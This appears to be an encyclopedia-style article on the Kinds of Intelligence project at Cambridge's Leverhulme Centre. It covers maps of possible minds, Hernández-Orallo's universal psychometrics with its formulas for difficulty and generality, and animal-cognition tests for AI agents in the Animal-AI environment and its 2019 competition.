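# The Kinds of Intelligence project: comparing and measuring human, animal and artificial minds

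## The project and the idea of a space of possible minds

Kinds of Intelligence is a research programme that compares the minds of humans, other animals and machines, and looks for ways to measure what each can do. It belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an interdisciplinary centre at the University of Cambridge that began work in 2016. The centre says it has a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and partners at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Templeton World Charity Foundation also gave the programme $214,733 for *Creative Intelligence*, a study of creativity in animals and machines that ran from July 2018 to December 2019.

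CFI's statement of the programme, *Kinds of intelligence*, starts from the difficulty of defining intelligence. Computers outperform people on many tasks, but without a clear definition it is hard to say whether or when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability, will arrive. The programme set out to combine findings from neurobiology and psychology with work in computer science and robotics. Its ultimate aim is "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid. CFI expected such a map to improve predictions about AGI and assessments of its benefits and risks.

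The project's members came from several disciplines. Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, led the project, and Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science lists her as the project's director; Henry Shevlin and John Burden are the current co-directors at CFI. In her work on creativity, Halina seeks an account that fits animals and machines without taking humans as the model. Lucy Cheke brings the methods of comparative cognition, which compares how different animal species perceive, learn and solve problems. According to her CFI profile, she studies how the brain represents what it cannot currently perceive, such as past events, possible future ones and hidden causes. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, works on measurement. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (2025), he gives his mission as understanding intelligence "with measurement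 as the main scientific tool", and his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* treats humans, animals and machines within one theory. Two AI researchers joined from Imperial College London: Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who also works at Google DeepMind, and Matthew Crosby, who helped to launch the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest that set artificial agents tasks from animal research.

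### From Sloman's space to Shanahan's plot

The idea of a space of minds is much older than the programme. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. According to the science writer Philip Ball (2022) in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman thought that discussion of the mind relied on a vague, intuitive notion and should include what researchers had learned about animals and computers. Sloman described the space as having many divisions and many extremes. He denied both that a single boundary separates things with minds from things without them and that minds form a smooth continuum.

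The space of possible minds is the range of all minds that could exist, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, pictured as points in a space whose dimensions are cognitive traits. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial minds and forms of intelligence that could have evolved but never did. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman asks researchers to study both minds and the sets of requirements they meet, which he calls niches. A design that suits one niche may do badly in another, so comparing minds usually produces a list of trade-offs rather than a ranking.

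In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) takes a more abstract approach. He equates all minds with software and proves, among other things, that there are infinitely many of them. This result establishes the size of the space but provides no dimensions for comparing, for example, a crow with a chess program.

In his 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica", Shanahan plotted entities on two axes, human-likeness and consciousness. The most interesting region combines high consciousness with low human-likeness. He uses "conscious exotica" for any beings that might fall there, which would be conscious but extremely different from anything in terrestrial biology. In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, an overview of his own work, he explains that he wanted to dispel the intuition that an entity could be so unlike us that nobody could ever know, even in principle, whether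 it was conscious. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he replies that words such as "conscious" have meaning only through what is public, which includes behaviour and brains, so there is no hidden fact that all possible evidence would miss.

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, uses the octopus to show how opinion about an animal's sentience can shift without anyone having direct access to its mind. He cites a review of the scientific evidence that set eight criteria for sentience and found with high confidence that octopuses meet seven. In 2022 the UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient in law.

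The consciousness axis is still open to challenge, partly on grounds that Shanahan himself has given. In 2018 he said that consciousness has several aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in a machine, which might, for instance, be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. Birch and colleagues (2020) question whether it makes sense to call an octopus more conscious than a bee, and distinguish five dimensions of animal consciousness: how rich an animal's perception is, how finely it feels things as good or bad, how unified its experience is at any one moment, how well integrated that experience is over time, and how aware it is of itself. Anyone who uses a single axis is in effect adding these five together without stating how much each one counts.

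### Coverage against data

Shanahan placed the points on his plot by judgement, whereas every point in a plot of the results from *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007) would rest on measurement. In that study, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same battery of tests, some about the physical world and others about the social world, to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. A news report, *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), describes a social task with food inside a tube. The children copied the experimenter's way of getting the food out, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

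Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children outperformed both ape species on the social ones. According to a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and her co-authors took this as evidence against the view that humans simply have more general intelligence, and proposed instead that humans evolved a special set of social skills for taking part in cultural groups.

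Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues (2018), whose co-authors include Halina, Cheke, Crosby and Hernández-Orallo, printed the two plots side by side in *Mapping Intelligence*. Shanahan's plot covers a wide range of minds but contains no measurements, while the plot from the ape study contains real scores for only three groups, all of them great apes. They call this a trade-off between completeness and empirical grounding. It has a practical cause, which is that a measured plot can only include subjects able to take the tests, and more varied minds have fewer tests in common. Toddlers and orangutans both have hands and want the reward, but some tasks would need redesigning for an octopus, and the tube task would have to be dropped to include a chess program.

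Some existing maps seem to avoid the trade-off, but each has a limitation. In a 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues asked people how much mind they ascribe to entities ranging from robots to the dead, and reduced the answers to two dimensions, agency and experience. The survey has real data and broad coverage, but it measures what people believe about minds. AI researchers often plot a system's game scores as a percentage of human performance, so humans always sit at 100%. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which fixed the Earth at the centre.

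### The proposed atlas of intelligence

To remedy this, they proposed an "atlas of intelligence", an open platform to which researchers would contribute. It would contain an inventory of cognitive systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests, and a repository of results. Users would choose systems and dimensions, and the platform would map the available measurements. They hoped to replace remarks such as "AI is at the level of the rat" with a trait-by-trait comparison of the rat's profile and that of a particular AI system.

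The inventory would be very broad. Besides individual animals and AI systems it would take in:

- collectives, such as swarms, corporations and whole societies
- hybrids, such as people with implants or digital assistants, and AI systems that rely on human computation
- extinct species and AI systems of the past
- alien and fictional minds, for speculation and theory

The authors deliberately left the dimensions open because researchers disagree about which attributes matter most in cognition, and a fixed list would have built one theory into the platform. Users would define dimensions themselves, combine narrow ones into broader skills, and compare behavioural traits with non-behavioural ones such as computational effort. The authors conceded that every measurement involves theoretical assumptions and asked only that these be as explicit as possible.

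Before publishing, the authors surveyed researchers in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy and design about their lists of motivations, uses, dimensions and kinds of system. Responses were generally positive, but the authors did not treat this as validation. They concentrated on open comments from more critical respondents, looking for omissions, duplicates and features nobody wanted. They left the detailed analysis to a separate survey report, but the 2018 paper does mention interest among respondents in collective intelligence, and in response it plots two imaginary five-member teams by IQ and social sensitivity. The authors went ahead with the project, warning of "potential pitfalls" and planning to start small.

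CFI later kept the name but changed the plan. With money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, it began a project to collect and synthesise research from across disciplines in a form accessible to all, as described on the project's page, *Atlas of Intelligences*. The team surveyed potential users about the trouble they have following research outside their own field. *The Atlas of Intelligences*, a white paper by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reports the results. As of November 2025, the project's page announced no finished atlas and invited readers to watch for news. A guide to the literature would be useful, but it can be made without shared tests or common axes, so it would not ease the trade-off between coverage and data.

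### Do minds share dimensions?

It is not clear that every mind has a value on the same set of traits, in the way that every place on a map has a latitude and a longitude. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, four members of the programme (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) point out that most humans have similar senses, bodies and cognitive capacities, so researchers can compare them fairly with one set of tasks. Animals differ far more. The mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, suits only species with good eyesight, and a tool-use test that suits an elephant or an octopus needs a different design for a fish. Artificial systems lack even the common ancestry that animals share.

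Failures are also hard to interpret. An animal may fail a reasoning task because it cannot reason in the required way, or because it cannot resist an impulse or stay focused on the apparatus.

This problem arises even among close relatives. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery from the 2007 study to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable with those of the apes. Monkeys and apes may really be that similar, or the battery may miss what separates them, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. According to Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, psychologists have rarely checked whether tests for animals measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Their review lists many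 influences on scores that have little to do with cognition. In tests of telling larger quantities from smaller ones, baboons and macaques did better with inedible tokens than with food, while capuchin monkeys did better with food, so the same change in test materials can raise one species' scores and lower another's.

However, when researchers retested some chimpanzees on 13 of the battery's tasks two years later, overall performance was fairly stable, and a meta-analysis covering 25 species found that cognitive performance is repeatable. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that non-cognitive factors are a minor source of error as long as experimenters control for them, though several primate tests need validating and perhaps redesigning. This is a reasonable defence of maps of primate minds based on measurements, but it does not extend to a map that includes a bee colony and a language model.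 Repeatable scores also show only that a test measures something stable, which could be a trait such as boldness rather than cognitive ability.

For wider comparisons, Shevlin and colleagues suggest more abstract dimensions that apply even to systems without bodies, such as how well a system carries information from one task to another or retains it over time. They also propose "intelligence profiles" based on the kinds of learning a system can do. Many organisms learn by association, fewer learn by watching others, and perhaps only humans and some birds use causal reasoning to work out a task. Halina has since pursued a related idea with the neuroethologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes their project, on major transitions in the evolution of cognition, as a new way to compare intelligences across the tree of life and in AI.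 An approach based on transitions is closer to Sloman's divided space than to a continuous one.

The axes of the space are also a human choice. Shanahan's human-likeness axis puts humans at one end by definition. In a talk synopsis published by AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, the speaker argues for mapping the properties of mind without giving priority to the human, and warns that using humans as the yardstick encourages people both to anthropomorphise AI and to devalue human thought as a machine-like process. Human choices would remain in the map even without the human-likeness axis, because human psychologists divided cognition into physical and social skills. Another CFI project, *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, starts from the concern that value judgements can go unnoticed in scientific theories and methods and gain authority from them. The history of intelligence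 testing supports this concern, since twentieth-century eugenicists used early psychometric measures against marginalised groups.

Users of the atlas would have chosen the traits themselves. That is fairer than imposing one list, but two users can find the same crow placed near different minds, because distance on such a map always depends on the traits chosen. No one has yet shown that a single set of traits suits every kind of mind.

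### Performance and ability

Even when researchers agree on the axes, they need to know whether to plot performance or ability. Performance is one system's score on one set of tasks, and it changes when the tasks change. Ability is a property of the system, inferred from its performance, that should stay the same when the mix of tasks changes. For example, a pupil with the same spelling ability all week may spell 18 of 20 words correctly on Monday but only 11 on Friday because the teacher picked harder words.

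This distinction corresponds to two kinds of testing. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does one particular task, as when a taxi firm times a new driver on the airport run. Ability-oriented evaluation uses varied, unfamiliar tasks chosen to reveal an underlying ability, as when a driving examiner tests a learner on roads they have never seen.

AI research has mostly relied on task-oriented evaluation, which is the right choice for a buyer who needs only one task done. It provides little evidence of what else a system can do, because developers can build the system specifically for the tested task. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself and could not apply its skill elsewhere. Shevlin and colleagues conclude that playing chess or Go never required general intelligence. A map of minds therefore needs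 abilities as its coordinates, because a mind placed by its test performance would move whenever someone changed the test. Researchers cannot observe abilities directly and have to infer them from scores. Methods such as ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a task requires, are attempts to make that inference systematic.

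## A universal measure of intelligence: The Measure of All Minds

Inferring an ability from test scores requires knowing how hard each item was, and for most tests the only evidence of that is how many people got the item wrong. In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) tries to derive difficulty from the task itself, so that people, animals and machines can be measured on the same scale.

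He calls the resulting field universal psychometrics. It extends psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, to what he calls the machine kingdom. The book's *Preface* (2017) defines this kingdom as every interactive system, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, individual or collective. Humans and other animals are special cases, alongside chatbots, robots, artificial swarms and machine-enhanced people.

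### Why existing tests do not carry over

The argument begins with IQ tests. A person who does well at number series usually does well at many other mental tasks, so psychologists can use a short test to estimate the rest. This link need not hold for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, treat this result as the main argument against giving such tests to machines.

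Researchers rely more on experience than on theory to decide which ability an animal test measures. AI benchmarks go out of date as the technology improves. For example, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, need repeated updating.

According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, all these tests lack a formal definition of the ability being measured, from which a designer could derive the items and their difficulty. They compare the tests to early thermometers, whose makers did not know exactly what they were measuring. Early thermometers were still useful, and so are IQ tests among humans, but problems arise when testers use them outside the population that gave the scores their meaning. The proposed remedy is to first define an ability as a set of information-processing tasks with a scoring rule, and only then work out how to present the tasks to each subject.

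### One task, many interfaces

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. But two interfaces can carry the same information and still produce very different scores. For example, humans would do much better on one of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's exercises if it were presented as a picture than as a string of characters.

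The tester therefore has to search for the best interface for each subject, and a low score may only mean the search failed. This happens even with humans. People assumed Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking.

In a first trial of the idea, humans and simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the humans did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and pointed out that its patterns were simple and that it did not test social behaviour. They may be right, but they judged the test by a prior belief about who is more intelligent, and a universal measure should eventually make it unnecessary to rely on such beliefs. They also left open whether universal tests are possible for all tasks, some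 or none.

### Difficulty as the length of a program

Algorithmic information theory supplies the measure of difficulty. In this theory, the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text consisting of "ab" a million times over is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. A million letters typed at random have no such shortcut, so the program has to contain nearly the whole text. This quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity:

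K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine that runs it. The formula gives the shortest program whose output on U is x.

No general procedure can compute K, partly because there is no way to tell in advance whether every candidate program will ever finish. The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a computable variant that also charges for running time, where τ(p) is the number of steps the program takes:

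Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) }

Suppose that only two programs produce a certain series. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, so its total is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. The other is 25 bits long but takes only 4 steps, so its total is 25 + 2 = 27 bits. Kt is the smaller total, 27 bits.

Kt measures difficulty by how long a solver with no prior knowledge would have to search for the answer, so it doesn't depend on data from human test-takers. Levin's universal search tries out programs while steadily raising the time allowed to each, and reaches program p after at most about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the length of the search.

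Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this in 1998 to build the C-test, in which the subject continues a series of letters. The series "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9 and continues with "m". The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a difficulty of 12 and continues with "g", because it interleaves the alphabet backwards with every second letter forwards. They excluded any series with two comparably simple continuations, such as "a, b, b, c, c". The next letter is "c" if each letter appears once more than the one before, but "d" if every letter after the first appears twice.

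In preliminary trials, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. This is good evidence that the formula captures something about difficulty for humans, but it does not make the C-test a test of intelligence. A review of the book, Bayesian Investor's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), praises the test's objective units but repeats Hernández-Orallo's concession that the test is too narrow, since Sanghi and Dowe's program of only 960 lines performs at human level on series of this kind.

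### Legg and Hutter's formula and the book's departure from it

A broader measure has to cover tasks in which the subject acts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as success across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
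- E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of one world, and it is not obvious why it should determine the weight given to success in each of many worlds.

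The weights also make an agent's score depend mostly on the simplest environments, even though the score is an average over all of them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, traces the problem to a confusion between the complexity of a task and that of its solution. In a letter series the two coincide, because the program that generates the series is also the answer. In an interactive task they come apart: a maze with elaborate walls is complex to describe, but it is easy if walking straight ahead leads to the exit. He therefore defines the difficulty h of a task μ by the shortest policy, or way of acting, that does well enough:

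h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

L(π) is the length of the policy, E[R(π, μ)] is its expected result on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall the tester will tolerate. Success at each level of difficulty can then count equally, and the total stays finite because an agent cannot succeed at a task whose difficulty exceeds the length of its program. For example, any task that an 80-bit program succeeds at has a difficulty of at most 80. If difficulty includes running time, as Kt does, the total is no longer guaranteed to be finite, so the tester has to limit the time or choose a range of difficulties.

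The book takes the same approach. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as one in which a tester considers difficulty first and gives more probability to problems that take fewer resources to solve.

The book also discusses a different weighting of environments, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. David Dowe, reviewing Hernández-Orallo's book, explains the idea as considering the aptitude of things in an environment in which they have evolved to survive. Such an environment contains rivals, prey and partners. Every animal mind developed in one, but it takes a long program to describe, so it has almost no weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. The drawback of the Darwin–Wallace distribution is that it is less neutral, since its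 weights depend on which agents happened to evolve.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle benchmark, proposes a narrower comparison. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that comparing humans with AI requires a shared scope of tasks and shared priors, or starting knowledge. The tester then compares how much experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. This is easier to interpret than a sum over all environments, but it only works for minds that share a scope of tasks.

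### The choice of reference machine

All of these complexities depend on the machine U. According to the invariance theorem, changing U changes K by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. The constant hardly matters for very complex objects but can dominate K for simple ones, which Legg and Hutter's weights favour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the resulting measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective", a notable concession because Hutter co-invented the measure. Choosing a "natural" machine does not help much, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. One can call a machine natural if another machine can imitate it with a short program, but then someone has to choose that other machine.

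The measure is also difficult to compute. Legg and Veness built a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by running randomly sampled programs as environments. They noted that the C-test had needed over two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. Hernández-Orallo replied that this effort is worthwhile because it is done before the test and lets agents face a few well-chosen items instead of thousands of useless ones.

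Hernández-Orallo's latest answer to both objections is a new C-test, presented in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). It uses a language model as the reference machine and ordinary prompts as programs. For the series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", one program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The program's score adds a measure of how improbable those words are under the model, given the series, to the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes to reach the answer. A second model searches for lower-scoring prompts, so each series' difficulty score is an upper bound that a better prompt could lower.

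With the open model Qwen3-14B as reference, 51 of 151 generated series passed every check. Twelve language models then took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). For the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate dropped below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item had a difficulty of 380 bits. A small model can therefore help to set and grade problems that much stronger models fail, although there are few items at the top of the scale.

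The choice of machine still affects the numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-third point was 190 bits with Qwen3-14B, 178 with a Phi-4 model and 283 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, although it came first with all three. So the ranking at the top seems more dependable than the number of bits. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. Specifying the machine makes the scale meaningful for humans and language models but less universal, since a difficulty that depends on knowing the map of Europe has no clear meaning for a crow.

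### What a general factor says about one machine

Psychologists usually approach general intelligence in humans through the *g* factor. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, attributes much of the variation to a single variable, which Spearman called *g*.

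This is a populational result, because it describes how differences between people correlate and depends on who took the tests. An IQ score is populational too, since it places a person relative to a reference group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong *g* can still include a few very specialised individuals. For machines, it is unclear what the population is. Anyone can copy a program, and enough copies of one unusual specialist would make all the other agents look like exceptions. Finding *g* in humans is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular machine that passes a law exam can also handle a simple maze.

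### The generality metric

The 2021 paper offers a measure that needs only one agent's results and a difficulty for each item. The measure separates capability, the level of difficulty the agent reaches, from generality, how evenly it succeeds on items up to that level. Let ψ(h) be the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on items of difficulty h. All integrals run from zero to infinity.

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty.
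- Moment: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, which grows when successes lie at higher difficulties.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), which is zero when the agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it.
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

In this example, a test has ten difficulty levels covering the scale from 0 to 10, with the same number of items at each level. Agent A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above. Agent B solves half the items at every level. Agent C, added for contrast, solves only levels 6 to 10. All three solve half the test and have a capability of 5.

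For A, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For B, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. For C, M is 37.5, so the spread is √(75 − 25), or about 7.1.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ | Normalised generality γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all items up to level 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| B: half the items at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: only levels 6 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

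The last column makes tests with different scales comparable. If the hardest item has difficulty q, an agent with constant success has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and the least general agent possible has twice that. The normalised spread is:

s = √[ (S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)) / (2Ψ(q − Ψ) − Ψ(q − Ψ)) ]

Normalised generality is γ = −s. The fraction is negative for any agent that does better on easy items, so getting the stated range of −1 to +1 requires taking the root of its absolute value and then restoring the minus sign.

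High generality makes an agent predictable. Anyone who knows A's capability and an item's difficulty knows whether A will solve it, whereas difficulty doesn't help predict whether B will. This result applies only to the tasks in the test, so A could be perfectly general at letter series and useless at everything else.

### Findings on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to 13 combinations of tests and difficulty measures. In a maze test with 496 people, mean normalised generality was only 0.31, and about 13% of participants scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail the easier items. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general, which factor analysis could not have revealed.

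On the original C-test, the 48 human participants averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the humans, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones of another type. In an object recognition task, humans were the most capable and most general group, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. Humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, which none of the networks did.

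The animal results are less clear-cut. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from up to 71 earlier ones, and their mean generality was 0.28. Their success declined only slightly as the number of odours grew, which casts doubt on the usual assumption that a rat remembers a fixed number of odours and fails beyond that number. Mean generality was 0.91 for the primate test battery of Herrmann and her co-authors.

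Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems they studied. However, on at least one benchmark, made up of simple learning tasks, machines were more general than humans of similar capability. The AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the conclusion does not apply to current models.

The paper also examined Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that *g* is weaker among more able people. In the paper's terms, this means generality should fall as capability rises. Generality clearly fell only among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, where its correlation with capability was −0.32. With a different measure of how hard the same flowers were to classify, the correlation was +0.11, so a conclusion about generality can depend on how difficulty is measured.

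That choice also determines whether the metric is non-populational. In six of the 13 cases, including the chess and video-game tests, the difficulties came from the results of other agents, so the metric still depended on a population. The strongest evidence comes from cases where difficulty was a property of the item, such as the number of odours. Researchers later made a similar generality plot for the entries in a contest based on animal tests.

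### Whether general intelligence is one thing

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that intelligence may be a family of loosely related abilities, so a test of general intelligence might have no single thing to measure. They find that language models with higher scores on ARC do not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence against a single underlying ability, since voters may be rewarding something else, but it shows that an "intelligence" score can be a poor guide to which model people will like.

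Dhar and colleagues propose to keep generality but drop the assumption of a hidden capacity behind it. The 2021 paper is compatible with this, because its metric describes a pattern of success without explaining it. However, Dhar and colleagues' formula differs from the one they cite. It measures how widely successes scatter around their average difficulty, so agents A and C would get the same score even though C fails every easy item. The original formula avoids this by measuring spread from the easy end of the scale.

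Both formulas still require every item to be placed on a single scale of difficulty. Maze difficulty depends on features such as size and number of steps, while odour difficulty depends on the number of scents, and there is no way to convert one into the other. Kt could in principle provide a common unit, but the C-tests so far consist only of series. If abilities are separate, each may need its own scale, as in ADeLe's rubric-based scales.

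## Animal cognition tests for artificial agents

Comparative psychologists have inferred animals' abilities from their behaviour for more than a century, because animals cannot describe what they know. Members of the Kinds of Intelligence project brought these methods to AI through Animal-AI, a virtual laboratory in which artificial agents take tests modelled on those for apes, crows and chicks.

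### How experimenters infer an ability

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes three principles that animal experiments usually follow. The experiment assumes that the animal has some basic functions, such as moving about, recognising shapes and wanting food. Success requires both these functions and the skill under study. The experimenter removes or controls for anything else that could produce success.

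A radial maze tests spatial memory. Food lies at the ends of several arms that meet in the middle, and a rat that remembers where it has been will visit each arm once instead of returning to empty ones. A rat could also succeed by smelling the remaining food, so experimenters mask the odour.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes two more precautions, both against learned routines. Experimenters often record only an animal's first encounter with a new set-up, since after many trials it may simply have learned a sequence of movements that works. They also test the same skill in several set-ups that use different materials and require different movements.

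AI researchers commonly train an agent on many versions of a maze and then test it on further versions from the same source. Beyret and colleagues point out that an animal researcher would regard such training as a flaw in the experiment. An out-of-distribution test instead uses items that differ in kind from those in the agent's training. The items must also stay secret, because developers who know them can train for them.

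A psychologist testing a rat can assume that it knows how to walk around an obstacle, but an artificial agent may never have learned to. Animal-AI therefore includes a playground where agents can learn how the environment's objects behave before the test.

### The Animal-AI environment

The agent is a sphere in a walled arena 40 times its own width. It can move forwards or backwards and turn, but cannot jump or grasp. It sees through a single camera and senses its speed. Green and yellow balls serve as food, and touching a green one ends the episode. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor also ends it, with a penalty. The agent slowly loses reward over time, which encourages it to act quickly, and it passes if its total reward at the end exceeds a set threshold.

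Designers build the tests from opaque and transparent walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Some tasks imitate the primate test battery that Herrmann and her colleagues gave to toddlers and apes. No experimenter is present to stop a trial after the agent's first choice, as one could with an animal, so the designers sometimes start the agent on a raised platform. Once it drops off one side, it cannot climb back up to try the other.

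One task tests object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object after it has gone out of sight. The agent first sees a green ball in the middle of a red zone. The lights then go out, turning the camera image black, and the ball rolls behind a wall on the left. To pass, the agent must go around the wall and reach the ball.

Several simple rules could stand in for the ability:

- "Head for anything green" fails, because the ball is out of view.
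- "Go back to where the food last was" fails, because it leads into the red zone.
- "Always turn left" succeeds by luck.

Researchers can detect the last rule only with further set-ups, such as one with the wall on the right. Experiments with chicks have used two screens, only one of them large enough to hide the object, to see whether the chick searches behind that one. Researchers have since built more than 12,000 object-permanence tasks for Animal-AI. A failure is ambiguous too, since the agent may have lost track of the ball or may just be bad at steering around walls. The testbed therefore includes many introductory tasks that check each element separately.

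### The 2019 Olympics

The project first used the testbed in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which 60 teams spent four months training agents. The competition had 300 hidden tasks, each with three variants, for a total of 900 tests. Teams could build any training arenas, but when they submitted an agent they learned only how many tests it had passed. Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Crosby and colleagues sort the tasks into 12 categories, while the competition and later studies use ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty.

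The organisers hand-coded a baseline agent. It adds up the coloured pixels in the left and right halves of its view, then steers towards food colours and away from harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in eight of the categories. The mean covers only entries that beat the baseline overall.

| Category | Baseline | Mean entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes (choosing between two visible options) | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
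| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Detours around a barrier | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Numerosity (choosing the larger amount) | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

These scores are much easier to interpret alongside the baseline, which steers by colour. It scores 72.5% on the Y-maze tests, only 15.9 points below the best score of 88.4%. It also passes 41.1% of the numerosity tests without counting, probably because more food usually means more food-coloured pixels. The detour and object permanence tests are more informative, since the baseline scores zero on both.

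Entries scored, on average, about ten points below the baseline on support and gravity. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. The test was meant to measure whether agents understand falling objects, but it also partly measured whether they could recognise food above them.

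Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. He trained it in arenas he designed, studied its behaviour on his own tests, adjusted the arenas and rewards, and repeated the process. The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, and its network had a memory component. He also gave it a small bonus for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. This helped in some tasks, but in one later test Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for food that had dropped into a hole.

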